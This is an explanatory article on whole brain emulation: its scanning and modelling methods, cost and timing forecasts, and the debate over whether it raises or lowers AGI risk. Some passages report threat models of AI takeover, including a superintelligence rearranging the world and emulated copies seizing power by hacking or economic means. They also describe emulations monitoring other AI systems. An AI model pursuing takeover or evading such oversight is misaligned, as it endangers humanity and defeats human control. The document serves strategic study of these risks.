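# Whole brain emulation and artificial general intelligence: how they could interact, and whether emulation raises or lowers AI risk

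## What brain emulations and AGI are, and how one bears on the other

Whole brain emulation means making a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would over long periods. Nobody can do it yet. The resulting mind would be an emulated person, or emulation for short; some writers prefer "upload", "em" or "digital person". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do, and the term usually excludes emulations. Either technology would put minds of at least human ability onto computers. Researchers who fear a catastrophe from AGI have asked since at least 2009 whether emulation would make one more or less likely.

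### From a brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic method as scanning a brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on a computer. The model should then behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. Between the scan and the run, researchers would also have to find out how neurons behave.

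The scan has to record which neurons connect to which, through what kind of synapse and how strongly. The map of these connections is called the connectome. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates the information at roughly 100 bits per synapse, or about two petabytes. A microscope needs a resolution of about 15 nanometres to tell single synapses apart, and no instrument can image a whole living brain that finely, so laboratories work on preserved tissue. They use one of two methods that destroy the brain, either cutting it into sections some 30 nanometres thick for an electron microscope or swelling it sixteen- to twenty-four-fold in a gel so that light microscopes can pick out the synapses.

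A scan shows the brain at one instant. To simulate its activity, researchers also need the rules by which neurons respond to inputs and connections change. Finding those rules is called functionalization. Over milliseconds, a neuron follows equations that physiologists have tested for decades. Synapses also strengthen or weaken, sometimes for only a second or so and sometimes more lastingly over minutes and hours. Over days and weeks, the brain grows new synapses and prunes old ones. Researchers know less about the rules for slower changes. A model with only the fast rules might act plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would fall short of an emulated person because it could not learn or form memories.

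The last step is to run the model, which takes a large computer and a simulated body and surroundings, since a brain without sight, hearing or touch would have nothing to respond to. The 2026 memo gives a rough estimate that emulating one person at normal human speed would take the computing capacity of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though no one has built such a machine. According to the same memo, the most advanced model of a whole animal is of the roundworm *C. elegans*. It reproduces simple movement, but it does not learn and is not a copy of any individual worm.

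Sandberg and Bostrom's approach rests on the hypothesis that a complete database of the brain's parts, together with the local rules for how the brain's state changes from moment to moment, is enough to emulate it. If so, engineers could run a mind without knowing how its parts produce intelligence, much as someone can copy a program without being able to write it.

Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguished emulation from mere simulation formally. Suppose a brain's state *x*(*t*) changes under inputs *I* by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and the brain produces outputs *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule is also *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this definition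 is too demanding for brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and then two copies with slightly different starting states drift apart. They therefore suggested a softer standard, under which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that an emulated person would live a life the original could have lived.

### Other ways to build a mind

De novo AGI is AGI that engineers design or train without copying a brain. Today's large language models are part of this approach. Developers train them on human text until their outputs resemble what people write. In the notation above, this training fits *O* but doesn't determine *f*. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between imitating behaviour and replicating the architecture that produces it.

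Neuromorphic AI uses some features of brains without copying any one person's brain. Bostrom, writing for The Conversation in 2014, described it as AI that takes some elements from biology but doesn't attempt full biological realism. If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns and programmers wrote that method into a machine, the machine would learn somewhat as people do but wouldn't have any particular person's memories or character.

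A partial brain emulation captures some of what makes brains capable but is not a whole person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 forum post, counts even a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron as a partial emulation. Anyone working towards a whole emulation is likely to produce partial ones first, and these can readily be used to build neuromorphic AI.

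These kinds of mind would get their aims from different sources. A good enough emulation would start with the beliefs, desires and personality of the person scanned, though these could change later. A de novo system has whatever aims, if any, its training produced. A neuromorphic system could learn in a humanlike way but have drives that no human has.

### What an emulated person could do that a biological one cannot

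An emulated person is data and a running program, so whoever controls the computer can treat it like other software and, most importantly, copy it. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, but an operator could duplicate an emulated expert in the time it takes to copy the data. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, noted that copies would start out alike, then diverge and deal with one another as a new kind of relative. The number of copies would depend on the available hardware. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon pointed out that if computers accumulate for years before the software for digital minds exists, the first success could quickly lead to billions of copies. This stockpile of computers is usually called a hardware overhang. At tens of thousands of chips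 per mind, there would be far fewer than billions of early emulated people.

Emulations could also run faster or slower than a biological brain. To illustrate, Salamon imagined emulated researchers who ran a thousand times faster than people, so that a project four years ahead of its rivals would gain four thousand years of thinking time. The 2026 memo's estimate for early emulations is at most about five times human speed, which would turn the same lead into at most about twenty years. A slower emulation would use less computing power for each hour of outside time.

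An operator could pause an emulated person, store the file and start it again later. Backups would protect against accidents, and software does not age. An operator could also restore an earlier version of the person, who would then remember nothing since the save. Salamon gave the example of saving yourself at a moment of peak productivity and reloading that version whenever you begin to feel different. She added that a dictator could do the same to keep people's goals fixed.

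Editing would be harder, because the brain did not evolve as separate modules that an engineer could swap. Salamon compared it to "spaghetti code". But an experimenter could alter a copy, test it, then duplicate it if it worked or discard it if it didn't. Repeating this often enough could raise ability, but it could also cause value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about. The emulated person might not be the one who decides what to copy, erase or alter.

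### Four ways emulation could change the risk from AGI

The worry about AGI starts with a machine good enough at research to improve its own design repeatedly. I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A system far more capable than people could rearrange the world to suit its aims, and Salamon argued that most changes on that scale would kill everyone. Alignment, the task of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend, has no established solution for systems that powerful.

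Research towards emulation could alter this risk before anyone has been emulated. It draws on computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and Salamon observed that progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI. Such side effects are called spillover, and Bostrom discusses them as "technology coupling". They need not all be harmful. For example, one participant in the 2026 debate under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* hopes that connectomes will help explain how brains produce drives such as compassion, which might be useful for alignment.

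If emulated people arrive before AGI, they could be dangerous in ways that don't involve de novo AI. *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that minds that never die could lock in their values, in the worst case through a stable totalitarian state. Salamon suggested that copies of a single person might take over, either economically or by hacking.

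If emulations arrived before AGI, they would also change who builds AGI and how. Emulated scientists could design it faster than biological ones, or agree not to build it. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, proposed that many fast copies could monitor less humanlike systems, and that plentiful thinking time would favour theoretical understanding over brute computing force. Careless builders could also use emulations to work faster. Humanity would still face a second transition when more capable AGI arrived in a world that already had emulated people.

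AGI may instead come first and then do the remaining science needed for emulation. Emulated people might then supply large amounts of trustworthy human judgement, or they might add nothing because AI systems already do the same work for less money. Salamon also mentioned in passing a mixed order, in which a partly controlled AGI produces emulations, and they go on to build a more sophisticated AGI.

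One emulation programme can affect AI risk through several of these channels, and in opposite directions, so knowing one effect is not enough to know the total. For example, the programme might speed up neuromorphic AI for twenty years and then produce emulated scientists who make AGI safer.

### A short history of the question

The 2008 roadmap came out of a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. It dealt with the technical question of what researchers would have to build and discover before emulation became feasible. The participants deliberately left social consequences and ethics for later meetings.

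People concerned with AGI soon began to discuss emulation. A workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit included an informal poll on whether emulation would offer a safer route to AGI. In 2010 Shulman asked how evolutionary pressure would affect groups of copied emulations. Salamon and Shulman then asked whether emulation could serve as a platform for building safe AGI, and whether anyone could make emulation come first. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2011) lists Salamon's session on the subject for 4 August 2011. After the 2011 Singularity Summit, a two-day workshop considered whether humanity should accelerate the technologies that lead to emulation. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the results, and readers debated them in the forum thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*.

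In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described emulation as one of several paths to machines far beyond human ability and asked, in a chapter on strategy, whether promoting it would be wise. The Carboncopies Foundation, a group devoted to emulation, discussed the subject at a meeting in March 2019, which Wiley (2019) summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*.

By 2023 many people expected AGI much sooner than before, so the question became whether a concerted effort could bring emulation forward far enough to lessen the danger from unaligned AGI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records a meeting in Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May where some thirty researchers considered this. Sandberg, who chaired the workshop with Allison Duettmann, gave a talk whose title listed the possibilities: "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too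 Late?"

The 2025 survey updated the technical side of the roadmap. By its count, fewer than 500 people work in the field worldwide. The forum debates of 2026 were mainly about two questions. One post was about whether emulation research does harm in pursuit of a goal that would itself be good. The LessWrong memo covered whether emulation could arrive in time to affect the transition to AGI, and whether it would matter if it did.

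### The judgements to make, in order

A view on whether emulation raises or lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on answers to these questions:

1. Which is likely to come first, emulation or AGI, and by how many years?
2. How much does research towards emulation speed up dangerous AI, compared with how much it speeds up emulation or helps alignment?
3. Would an emulated person keep the original's character, and could others trust that person with great power?
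4. How dangerous would a world with emulated people and no AGI be?
5. If AGI comes first, what could emulated people still contribute?
6. How would biological humans fare among emulated people and AI systems?
7. Taking all this together, is the total risk lower if emulation comes first or if AGI does?

The last of these compares two worlds, and answering it does not settle whether anyone should fund the research. Even if finished emulation technology would lower the risk, a research programme may stop halfway, finish too late or supply its results to other AI projects. Suppose, for illustration, that a working emulation would cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and that a research programme raises the chance of having it in time by one percentage point. The programme then lowers the risk by a tenth of a point, which is outweighed if spillover raises the risk by more than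 that. Research could also help even if emulated people would be dangerous to have around, for example if an early connectome project taught alignment researchers something useful.

The distinction also explains how a person could consistently hold two early views that seem opposed. Most participants in the 2009 poll thought that emulation would be a safer route to AGI, while the group that met after the 2011 summit advised against accelerating emulation technology.

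## Estimating which will come first

No one has emulated any animal well enough to establish a trend, so forecasters estimate each part of the task separately. *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2013) names four parts: a way to scan the brain, a way to turn the scan into a model, a computer able to run the model, and a simulated body and surroundings. Forecasts should also account for tests on animals, because scanning destroys the brain, and a team that found it had missed an important molecule could not scan the same person again.

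Some of this work can be done in parallel, and the slowest part determines when that work is finished. Other parts must be done one after another, so their durations add up.

### Scanning a human brain

The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show the synapses measures about one cubic millimetre. A whole brain has about 1.2 million times that volume. Its 86 billion neurons have an estimated 170 trillion synapses, but published estimates range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

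Researchers usually scan brains with electron microscopes, the fastest of which record 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, so one microscope at the higher speed would need about 80 years to scan it. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years, the figure in the 2026 memo. Each microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, with similar sums for maintenance, and the memo estimates the total cost at around $100 billion.

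No one has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. The memo treats the 80 scope-years as the record of a finished scan, but the number is a projection. Other projections are close to it. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimating that 20 microscopes would need about five years to scan a mouse brain. For a human brain, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that 30,000 microscopes would need ten years.

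Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. The leading method for tracing every neuron this way, LICONN, swells tissue about sixteenfold and images it with a standard light microscope, resolving about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Another microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 56 times as many voxels a second. If it could image tissue prepared for LICONN, one microscope would take about 16,000 years. At up to $250,000 each, the 16,000 microscopes needed to finish in a year would cost up to about $4 billion.

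Nobody has combined the two. ExA-SPIM resolves about 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth in tissue swollen fourfold, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. No laboratory has expanded tissue at close to the scale of a human brain, and no one knows how to control distortion across that many samples. The difference between $100 billion and $4 billion therefore depends on an instrument that does not exist yet.

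A one-year scan would also be a large factory operation. Workers would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks and put each through four or five days of embedding, swelling, staining and imaging. The memo's plan includes 1,000 to 2,000 staff. Manufacturers currently make only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds a year.

After imaging, software has to follow each neuron through the images, and people have to correct its mistakes. Experts working on the human cubic millimetre spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours. The Wellcome estimate for a mouse brain put imaging at $200–300 million and human proofreading at a further $7–21 billion. But proofreading time is falling fast. In 2018, a team needed 11.2 hours of labour to reconstruct each fly neuron, while the later FlyWire project, which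 mapped the adult fly brain, cut proofreading to about 19 minutes per neuron. The memo's author expects AI to remove this bottleneck entirely once AGI exists.

### Finding the rules that neurons follow

Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry. Light microscopes can pick out about 20 kinds of protein in expanded tissue, although each additional round of staining adds imaging time. Nobody yet knows how many of these details a model needs, so a team might not know what to record in the scan until functionalization is well advanced.

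The rules for fast signalling are the least uncertain. The main open choice is whether to model each neuron as a single point or as several connected compartments. Using compartments takes about 100 times as much computation. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that fast signalling tolerates a good deal of error.

The rules for lasting change in synapses are much less certain, and they seem to be sensitive to small molecular differences. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation, a change to one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style, and lack of sleep disrupts memory consolidation. If a model got these rules slightly wrong, the emulated person might stay coherent but drift away from the original's character, as someone might after years on a drug. The errors could also push the model into states that no living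 brain can reach.

Researchers also have trouble observing the changes in synapses that they need to describe. To track a synapse over a week, they would have to image it repeatedly in a working brain, but the instruments that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. They can repeatedly measure neurons grown in a dish, but these may not change as they would in a brain.

Most existing models avoid the problem by keeping the strength of every long-term connection fixed. A model of a human brain built this way might recognise a face or finish a sentence, but it could not remember a conversation afterwards. It therefore could not do research or oversee AI systems, since both require learning during the work.

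Laboratories could try to collect the missing rules directly by growing neurons of a known type, stimulating them in a known way, chemically fixing them after a set time and reading out their molecular state. The 2026 memo puts the cost at $30 to $100 per measurement, so a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. No one knows how many it would take. Physiologists worked out the classic timing rule for one type of synapse from about a hundred recordings, but the brain has between a hundred and a thousand types of neuron, and nobody has tried to work out the full rules for even one. Molecule-by-molecule simulation could replace some of the experiments, but each simulated measurement currently costs $20,000 to $2 million. Most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, though. If so, the field would pay for the rules roughly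 once, and each later emulation would need little more than a scan.

Computing power is the part of emulation closest to ready. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a model by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion simplified neurons, which ran on 14,012 graphics processors at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The modellers took its wiring from brain images with a resolution of three millimetres, so the model tests the hardware but does not reproduce any particular person's brain. A detailed emulation at normal speed would need the 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips mentioned earlier. That is a small fraction of the world's AI computing stock, which the memo estimates will reach about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, based on another forecast.

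### How far the animal work has come

Small animals let researchers test all these parts together. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* compares five species, and its figures show that mapping and recording have advanced at different rates.

| Species | Neurons | Mapped finely enough to see synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several animals | About half |
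| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Upper third of the brain, cell by cell |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about a millionth of the brain | About 100 with one probe |

Microscopes can take years to scan preserved brain tissue, but neurons' activity has to be recorded while the brain is alive. Light scatters too much in a mouse's brain for microscopes to follow single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down, and no foreseeable technology would record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person. Researchers modelling mammal brains will therefore have to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, after learning in small animals how those features relate to its activity.

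No one has yet emulated even the nervous system of the worm C. elegans, almost forty years after White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986. The best integrated model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It represents 136 of the 300 neurons in detail, places them in a simulated body in fluid, and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards a chemical. The team checked its models of single neurons against electrical recordings from five representative neurons, then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled real recordings. Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, and the researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

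Other worm research suggests that a connectome may not be enough. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also affect one another through chemicals released outside synapses. No worm simulation yet includes the neuropeptides that carry many of these signals. Worms may depend on them more than mammals do, so it is unclear how far the result applies to mammalian brains.

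The best evidence on the other side comes from the fly. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the FlyWire connectome. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour and used its predicted neurotransmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited others. They tuned only one number, a scale for the strength of all synapses, so that activating the fly's sugar sensors at 100 hertz brought a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% matched experiments. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the tests covered only two circuits, which biologists already knew well. The model's neurons are also silent until stimulated, and its connections never change. Shiu is also an author of the 2025 survey that reports the result.

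The model had no body. Other groups have built detailed simulated fly bodies, and someone could connect one to a connectome-based brain. A video of such a fly walking would be weak evidence of emulation, because Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary artificial neural network to make a simulated fly walk, turn and fly realistically without using a connectome. To judge a claim of an embodied fly emulation, we need to know which movements the brain model produces, how much a trained controller contributes, and whether the fly responds correctly when researchers silence neurons that weren't used to tune the model.

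Work on mice still covers only parts of the brain, and nobody has modelled a whole mouse brain based on its own wiring. Laboratories now aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. Billeh and colleagues (2020) modelled a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and 179,000 simpler ones around it, and independent experiments later confirmed some of the model's wiring predictions. A follow-up study found that the model's electrical currents did not match recordings, so the researchers had to adjust the connections and add feedback.

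### Forecasts for the first human emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used the list of parts to estimate a range of dates. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the results. In each of 100,000 runs, the program drew how much biological detail an emulation would need, which determined the computing power required. It then drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a future path for computing prices, and calculated when a project could afford the hardware.

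Serious research on scanning began at a random time in the next 30 years, and scanning succeeded around ten years after that, give or take ten. Sandberg gave the neuroscience a wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because he thought it the hardest part to estimate. Emulation arrived when the last part did:

*T*(emulation) = max[*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience)]

In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% fell before 2040. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became good enough. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combined his own guesses. When he used a different set of historical computer prices, the median moved to 2059.

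The dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the model also recorded which part came last. It was hardware in 56% of the main runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If the 2026 memo's chip estimate is right, the hardware is more or less ready, and only scanning and neuroscience remain. Which part comes last affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, researchers can already emulate smaller animals, and everyone can see human emulation coming. If it is neuroscience, Sandberg thought the breakthrough could be sudden, perhaps after most people had long believed the field was making no progress.

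Expectations in the field were not much firmer five years later. Tech Brew (2019) reported that Randal Koene, the chairman of Carboncopies, would be "astonished" by even a simple mouse upload within 20 years and "equally astonished" if nobody had emulated a human brain within a century.

Schons, who led the 2025 survey, gives the most detailed recent estimate, in an article that the 2026 memo quotes. He assumes that researchers first succeed in emulating a brain of fewer than a million neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, suggests that emulations of such animals could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. If that works, Schons optimistically estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would come in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. But he says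 that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50, which could push human emulation to almost 2100.

The memo's author broadly accepts these dates but thinks they refer to an easier goal than the one that matters here. He takes Schons to mean a generic human brain with fixed synapses. An emulated person who could learn and who kept the original's personality would come later.

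### Comparing the dates with forecasts for AGI

The 2026 memo predicts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, by the early or middle 2030s. That would be more than ten years before Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s. The memo concludes that the two sets of dates have essentially no overlap. This slightly overstates the gap, because the memo's 20-year limit is 2046, close to Schons's date.

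Even if AGI took until the middle of the century, and so seemed likely to arrive at about the same time as whole brain emulation, AI systems that fell short of AGI could still transform research, or do serious harm, some years earlier.

Schons's date, by contrast, assumes good budgets and earlier success with smaller brains. According to the memo's interpretation, it is also the date for a model that cannot learn. If AGI were compared with an emulated person who can work for months, the emulation date would be later, perhaps by decades.

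The dates are also linked, because emulation researchers rely on AI to trace neurons and fit models. Slower progress in AI would probably delay emulation too. Emulation would have its best chance of coming first if AGI took most of the century or never arrived. Even then, it would be far from certain, because emulation might also take that long or never arrive. On present estimates, AGI is much more likely to come first.

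### The delay if AGI comes first

AGI would not bring emulation at once. Software could design experiments and trace neurons very quickly, but neurons still take time to grow and tissue takes time to prepare. The 2026 memo sets out three steps for a superintelligent AI, that is, one far beyond human ability:

- Functionalization would take 3 to 12 months. Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature. Two batches, one to find the rules and one to test them, would take about three to six months. If simulation turned out to be a poor substitute for experiments, three or four batches would take six to twelve.
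- Validation on mice would take 2 to 4 months. The team would scan at least one mouse, run the model and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Each correction would add weeks or months.
- The human scan would take 2 to 4 months, with many microscopes working in parallel.

The steps mostly have to be done in order. A mouse model is of little use until researchers have provisional rules to run it with, and it would be reckless to destroy a person's brain before the method had worked on a mouse. The ranges add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's own estimate is about six months if nearly everything goes right and quite possibly more than twelve, with around $10 billion of equipment to speed up the final scan. Some work could overlap, such as building the microscopes while biologists were still growing neurons. The imaging would take 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing it in three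 months would require about 64,000 microscopes.

These calculations are rough, and the author used the AI model Claude extensively to make them. Two to four months also seems short for the tests on mice. The doubtful rules are those that govern slow change, so a team would want to check that an emulated mouse still learned and behaved normally after months of experience. Early emulations would run at no more than about five times normal speed, which limits how much that test could be sped up. The memo acknowledges that long-term behaviour is particularly hard to validate, and that a cautious project might test monkeys before people.

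The estimate also assumes that a superintelligence will do the work. If the first AGI were only about as capable as a good scientist, the delay would be longer. It could be shorter if someone found a faster way to scan. The author doubts this is possible, because any method has to extract petabytes of data from features about 15 nanometres across, but he says he did not look hard for alternatives.

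By the memo's estimate, if AGI were ten years away, everything the field produced before then would shorten the delay by only about two months. AI systems could soon repeat or improve on most of that work, but they would still need to run the experiments on growing neurons, which determine how fast the field can progress.

### What could reverse the order

Much larger budgets might bring emulation sooner. Emulation research currently receives perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. Schons estimates that a first human emulation would cost tens of billions, a modest part of one year's AI spending. But a field of fewer than 500 people could not use that much money quickly, because new laboratories take years to build and their staff take years to train. According to the memo, heavy funding would probably have almost no useful effect if AGI is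 less than five years away. With twenty years or more, it could make a real difference.

A long halt to AI development would do more to change the order. How long it would need to last depends on when it began. If governments stopped AI near today's level, emulation would still take about two decades on Schons's optimistic dates, and perhaps several decades more. If they stopped just short of superintelligence and let scientists use existing systems, the wait might be closer to the one or two years in the memo's sequence. In worlds where emulations would be useful, the author guesses there is a 10% chance that geopolitics would permit a moratorium.

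The third possibility is that a working mind needs much less biological detail than researchers fear. The fly model worked fairly well with wiring, transmitter types and a single tuned number. If a human model could work with as little detail, laboratories would need fewer measurements of neurons and fewer molecular labels in the scan. They would still need rules for learning, and they would still have to image the whole brain, which would take thousands of microscope-years even with the faster instruments. A behavior that involves memory would be a better test than feeding or grooming. Male flies, for example, remember being rejected by females and court less afterward. If a model built from a fly's connectome did the same without anyone tuning it to, the case for an early human emulation would be much stronger.

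## Judging whether emulation research speeds up dangerous AI

If AGI arrives before emulation, as seems likely, emulation research will affect it mainly through what other people learn from the work. A laboratory that spends years trying to emulate a human brain will learn a lot about brains. AI developers could use those findings, and AGI might then arrive sooner or in a more dangerous form, even if nobody ever finished an emulation.

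### How emulation research could lead to neuromorphic AI

Building an intelligent machine takes less knowledge of the brain than emulating a person, because its builders can invent a substitute for any part they do not understand. Neuromorphic AI would therefore probably become possible before emulation. Such a machine might learn as well as a person but lack the sympathy and shame that restrain most people.

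Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even someone who thinks emulation safer than de novo AGI might do better to promote de novo AGI, because a push for emulation could end in neuromorphic AI instead. He considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three. It would be messier than a de novo system, and so harder to align with any chosen values. An emulation might be messier still, but it would start with compassion and whatever other good qualities the original person had. Eth (2017) summarises the argument in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*.

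People had the same worry when the Singularity Institute's 2011 workshop advised against accelerating emulation technology. Those discussing the subject online attributed it to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The worry was that scanning and neuroscience might make powerful AI possible well before emulation, so faster scanning would mostly mean earlier AI. One reader of the workshop report asked whether its reasoning was also a case against accelerating de novo AI, and was told that it was.

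Some participants thought researchers could avoid much of the spillover. In the thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one commenter had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help dangerous AI as much as safe AI. The commenter guessed that emulation offered more projects that would add little to neuromorphic AI, but admitted knowing much less about that field.

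### The case that partial emulations do harm

A 2026 forum post argues that emulation research is harmful by default. Its author would accept considerable risks to get a faithful emulated person, or a group of them, because they might have a good chance of ending the danger from unaligned AGI. But the author roughly estimates that while solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a programme that makes any real progress will most likely end up in that range.

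The argument depends on partial brain emulations coming before complete ones. Some aspects of brains are much easier to capture than others. Small brains are easier than large ones, for example, and a neuron's electrical response is easier than the changes in its genes' activity over several hours. Researchers will therefore be able to copy some useful parts of a brain long before they can copy all of it. To avoid this, they would need something like a scanner that produced no data for the first 95% of its development and then all of it at once. The author thinks this is very unlikely, and suggests judging the difficulty of emulation by past attempts to model a single living cell in detail.

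AI developers would then take up the partial emulations. They have more computers and more experience of turning ideas about intelligence into working systems, and some are already looking for ideas in the brain. One example is Flourish, a company reportedly with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to collect data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". Another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

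One commenter proposed a more cautious path, from flies to mice to small primates and only then to people, because an emulated mouse would not become a superintelligence however long it ran. The author replied that while the careful team was still working on primates, someone else could take the model of the mouse's cortex (the outer layer of the brain, which does much of the learning), enlarge it many times and train it like any other neural network. This is a conjecture, since nobody has shown that an enlarged mouse cortex would be useful. But the reply does identify a weakness in the cautious plan, which would not control what other people do with the mouse model.

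### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Emulation researchers will be tempted to use machine learning wherever they lack biological data. Suppose a team can model how neurons fire but does not know how synapses change over days. It could put in an artificial learning rule and adjust it until the model performed well. The result might behave like the original person for thirty seconds, then less and less like them as the artificial rule changed its synapses.

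Training of this kind improves ability faster than it improves human likeness. A team can easily measure whether a model completes a task, but checking that it uses the same internal process as a particular person is much harder. Each round of training may therefore make the model more capable without making it more like that person. By the end, the team would have a working method for turning pieces of a brain into AI, which other developers could copy.

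Researchers already fill gaps this way in flies. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) set some of their model's parameters by training it to perform a task, and Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained theirs to reproduce behaviour. The pressure to do this would be greater with humans, because nobody can record a whole human brain cell by cell. The alternative is to infer what a neuron does from its structure. Holler and colleagues (2021) showed that the size of a synapse predicts its strength in mouse cortex. But strength is only one electrical property, and the 2026 author doubts that the same approach would recover the slower changes that learning depends on.

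### Keeping the research secret or leaving out the dangerous parts

A single well-funded project might do all the work in secret until it had emulated a person. The author doubts that it could stay secret. It would take many years and specialists from many fields, some of whom would leave and take what they knew with them. Even a rumour that a method worked would give outsiders a reason to try it.

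The project could also try to copy a brain without understanding it, which is possible in principle by recording and simulating every atom. In practice, researchers make emulation feasible by modelling and testing small parts of the brain to find out which details matter. Besides, a machine able to copy a whole brain could also copy a small patch of cortex, which someone else could then train.

Another way to limit the danger would be to model only fast electrical signals and leave out learning, so that AI developers would have no learning rules to take. But the emulated person would then be unable to learn, and the author thinks someone who works properly for only a minute would be about as useful as a present-day language model. Experiments on lasting changes in synapses would therefore help emulation most, but they are also the most likely to interest AI developers.

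The author lists several things that would change the verdict:

- Emulation turns out to be easy enough to reach in almost a single step.
- A model with electrical signals and no learning proves useful after all.
- AI developers find partial emulations hard to exploit.
- Flourish or another group works out the brain's learning algorithms but has not yet built a dangerous AI from them. An emulation project would then have few secrets left to leak, and a race to finish might be worthwhile.
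- Some kinds of research, such as mapping connections, turn out to reveal little about how the brain learns.

The author is not a neuroscientist, formed these opinions recently and has not searched hard for a plan that would avoid the problem.

One commenter objected that spillover hardly matters, because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without brain research. If governments ban AI research, no company can use the findings, and if they do not, companies will build superintelligence anyway. The author answered that emulation is only worth pursuing if human brains have some important ability that AI systems lack, and a project that puts this ability on a computer gives AI companies what they were missing. A ban would not stop every use of it either, since governments can restrict large computing projects much more easily than theoretical work. The author is more convincing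 about a ban, but the commenter's stronger point was that a complete recording of a brain might be as hard to interpret as a language model, whose every internal signal researchers can read without understanding how it thinks.

### What a connectome would reveal

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, agrees that trying to create a complete human emulation would probably do harm. But he strongly supports one part of the work, mapping the brain's connections. He gave his reasons in 2023 and defended them in the comments on the 2026 post.

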